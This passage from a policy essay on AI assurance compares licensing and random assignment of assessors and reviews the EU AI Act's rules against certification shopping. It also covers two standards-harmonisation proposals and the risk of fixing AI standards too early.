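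The history of credit ratings supports some of these worries. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began officially recognizing certain rating agencies, and regulators wrote those agencies' ratings into financial rules. Few new agencies gained recognition over the following decades, and official recognition didn't prevent agencies from issuing inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

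Desai would like minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate, but doesn't call for a government licence. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would put competitors without accreditation at a disadvantage. The proposals are still mostly sound, and several of them would bind Schellman too. Desai also warns that expensive assurance could exclude small developers. A $60,000 assessment would take 12 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $500,000 a year, but only a very small share of a large company's revenue.

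The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the government could assess the most powerful models itself. The paper comments on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, and that proposal assumes a new private market of assessors will develop. The institute argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent, with only about five leading developers to assess.

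A public assessor wouldn't depend on a developer for its next contract, but it could lack staff. In OpenAI's proposal, a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release. It couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. Public assessment is also much harder to extend to the thousands of companies that sell hiring tools and customer-service agents.

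### Assigning assessors and revealing refusals

Licensing changes who may assess, while assignment takes the choice of assessor away from the client. The table compares the two by the share of certified firms that are sound. It uses the five assessors from the earlier example, four of whom pass 10 per cent of unsound firms while the fifth passes 60 per cent. Half of all firms are sound, and sound firms always pass. Unsound firms that choose their own assessor keep trying until they pass or run out of assessors.

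| | Firms choose assessors and keep trying | An authority assigns one assessor at random |
|---|---|---|
| **All five assessors may work** | 58% | 83% |
| **Licensing removes the lenient assessor** | 74% | 91% |

Assignment helps more here because it stops firms from making repeated attempts as well as from seeking out a lenient assessor. Licensing helps more if most assessors are lenient. If three of the five pass 60 per cent of unsound firms, assignment alone gives 71 per cent and licensing alone gives 84 per cent, because random assignment will often send a firm to a lenient assessor. Licensing works this well only if the authority can identify the lenient assessors. In the Gujarat experiment, many auditors filed false reports even though they were already subject to official certification.

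When an authority assigns assessors at random, the assessor may know nothing about voice agents or medical tools, and the supplier has to show its confidential code to a firm it didn't pick. The authority could reduce both problems by drawing from a list of specialists and letting the supplier object to a direct competitor.

The EU AI Act includes a milder measure against certification shopping. A provider that applies to a notified body must declare in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another. Notified bodies must also tell each other about approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. A provider could still apply to another body after a refusal, but that body should know about the refusal.

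Customers won't necessarily learn of these refusals, and the rules don't help with the many high-risk systems that providers assess themselves. Extending the rules to voluntary schemes would be fairly inexpensive. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and AIUC could ask every applicant about earlier attempts at certification and put the answer on the certificate, although an applicant might lie unless the schemes shared their records.

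### Two plans for harmonisation

Two recent proposals to reduce the fragmentation of AI rules combine better checking with fewer differences between texts. Schiff proposes closer coordination among standards bodies, crosswalks between frameworks, independent accreditation of auditors and public reporting. Organisations would adopt frameworks in layers suited to their capacity and accept a good-enough choice instead of searching for the perfect one. Schiff would also involve people affected by AI in writing and applying the rules, which legal defences and customers' purchasing policies don't normally do.

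Faveri and colleagues looked for lessons in nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. Their plan for standards bodies has five phases: building shared infrastructure to keep standards coherent, speeding up AI standards, establishing certification and assurance as "the Unifying Layer", finding designs that respect national sovereignty, and broadening participation. They hope consistent rules will reduce "regulatory venue shopping", in which an international company picks the country with the easiest rules.

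| What needs to change | Schiff | Faveri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too many overlapping texts | Coordination and crosswalks | Shared infrastructure for coherence |
| Slow standards bodies | Living standards and rapid-response taskforces | Faster standards development |
| Weak checking | Independent accreditation and public reporting | Certification and assurance as a unifying layer |
| Missing voices | Stakeholder participation | Broader representation |

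Accreditation and public reporting would help buyers compare assessors, but accredited assessors with public reports would still have to attract clients. Public reporting would help more if it covered refusals and abandoned applications.

The order of reforms also matters. The roadmap for governments by Faveri and colleagues puts early standardisation in the first 18 months and starts building verification systems in month 24. Companies would then be following new standards before anyone could reliably check compliance. Information security developed in roughly this order, and it ended up with widely shared standards but uneven checking. Starting both together would be slower, but trying to test a requirement often reveals that it is too vague.

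Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the work by Faveri and colleagues, and one of the four authors is head of AI policy at Armilla AI. The report declares no conflicts of interest. It recommends giving assurance a central role, which could bring Armilla business.

### Fixing a rule too early

When a law or a large customer selects a standard, it makes the standard's mistakes harder to avoid. For example, in the early 2000s NIST advised organisations to make people change their passwords regularly, and many other rule-writers adopted the idea. People responded by choosing weak passwords and changing one character each time. NIST reversed its advice in 2017, but PCI DSS, the card industry's standard, did not offer shops an alternative to 90-day changes until 2022.

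AI standards face a greater risk of being fixed too early because so much is still unknown. If a state had made one method of recording an agent's actions a condition of legal protection in 2024, companies would have had little reason to try another. Competition among frameworks is most useful at this stage, and suppliers would lose some of that benefit if every large customer demanded the same certificate before anyone had compared the alternatives.

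Defenders of early rules can answer that lawmakers can plan for revisions. Texas refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so the state doesn't have to amend its law when NIST updates it. Ohio offers a similar defence to companies sued over data breaches if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, and gives them a year to comply with each revision.

The drawback of automatic updating is that an outside body can change what a law requires. In July 2025 the federal government's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework. A federal political decision could therefore change the conditions for a legal defence in Texas without a vote by the Texas legislature. Lawmakers could limit this by naming a specific edition of the framework and requiring a review every two years, though a busy legislature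 may miss the deadline.

Faveri and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions and measurements early and keeping governance frameworks adaptable. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, wouldn't force companies to use the same safeguards. Setting a required pass mark early is riskier, because suppliers that have built their products to meet it have a reason to oppose any change, even if later evidence shows that the mark was wrong.
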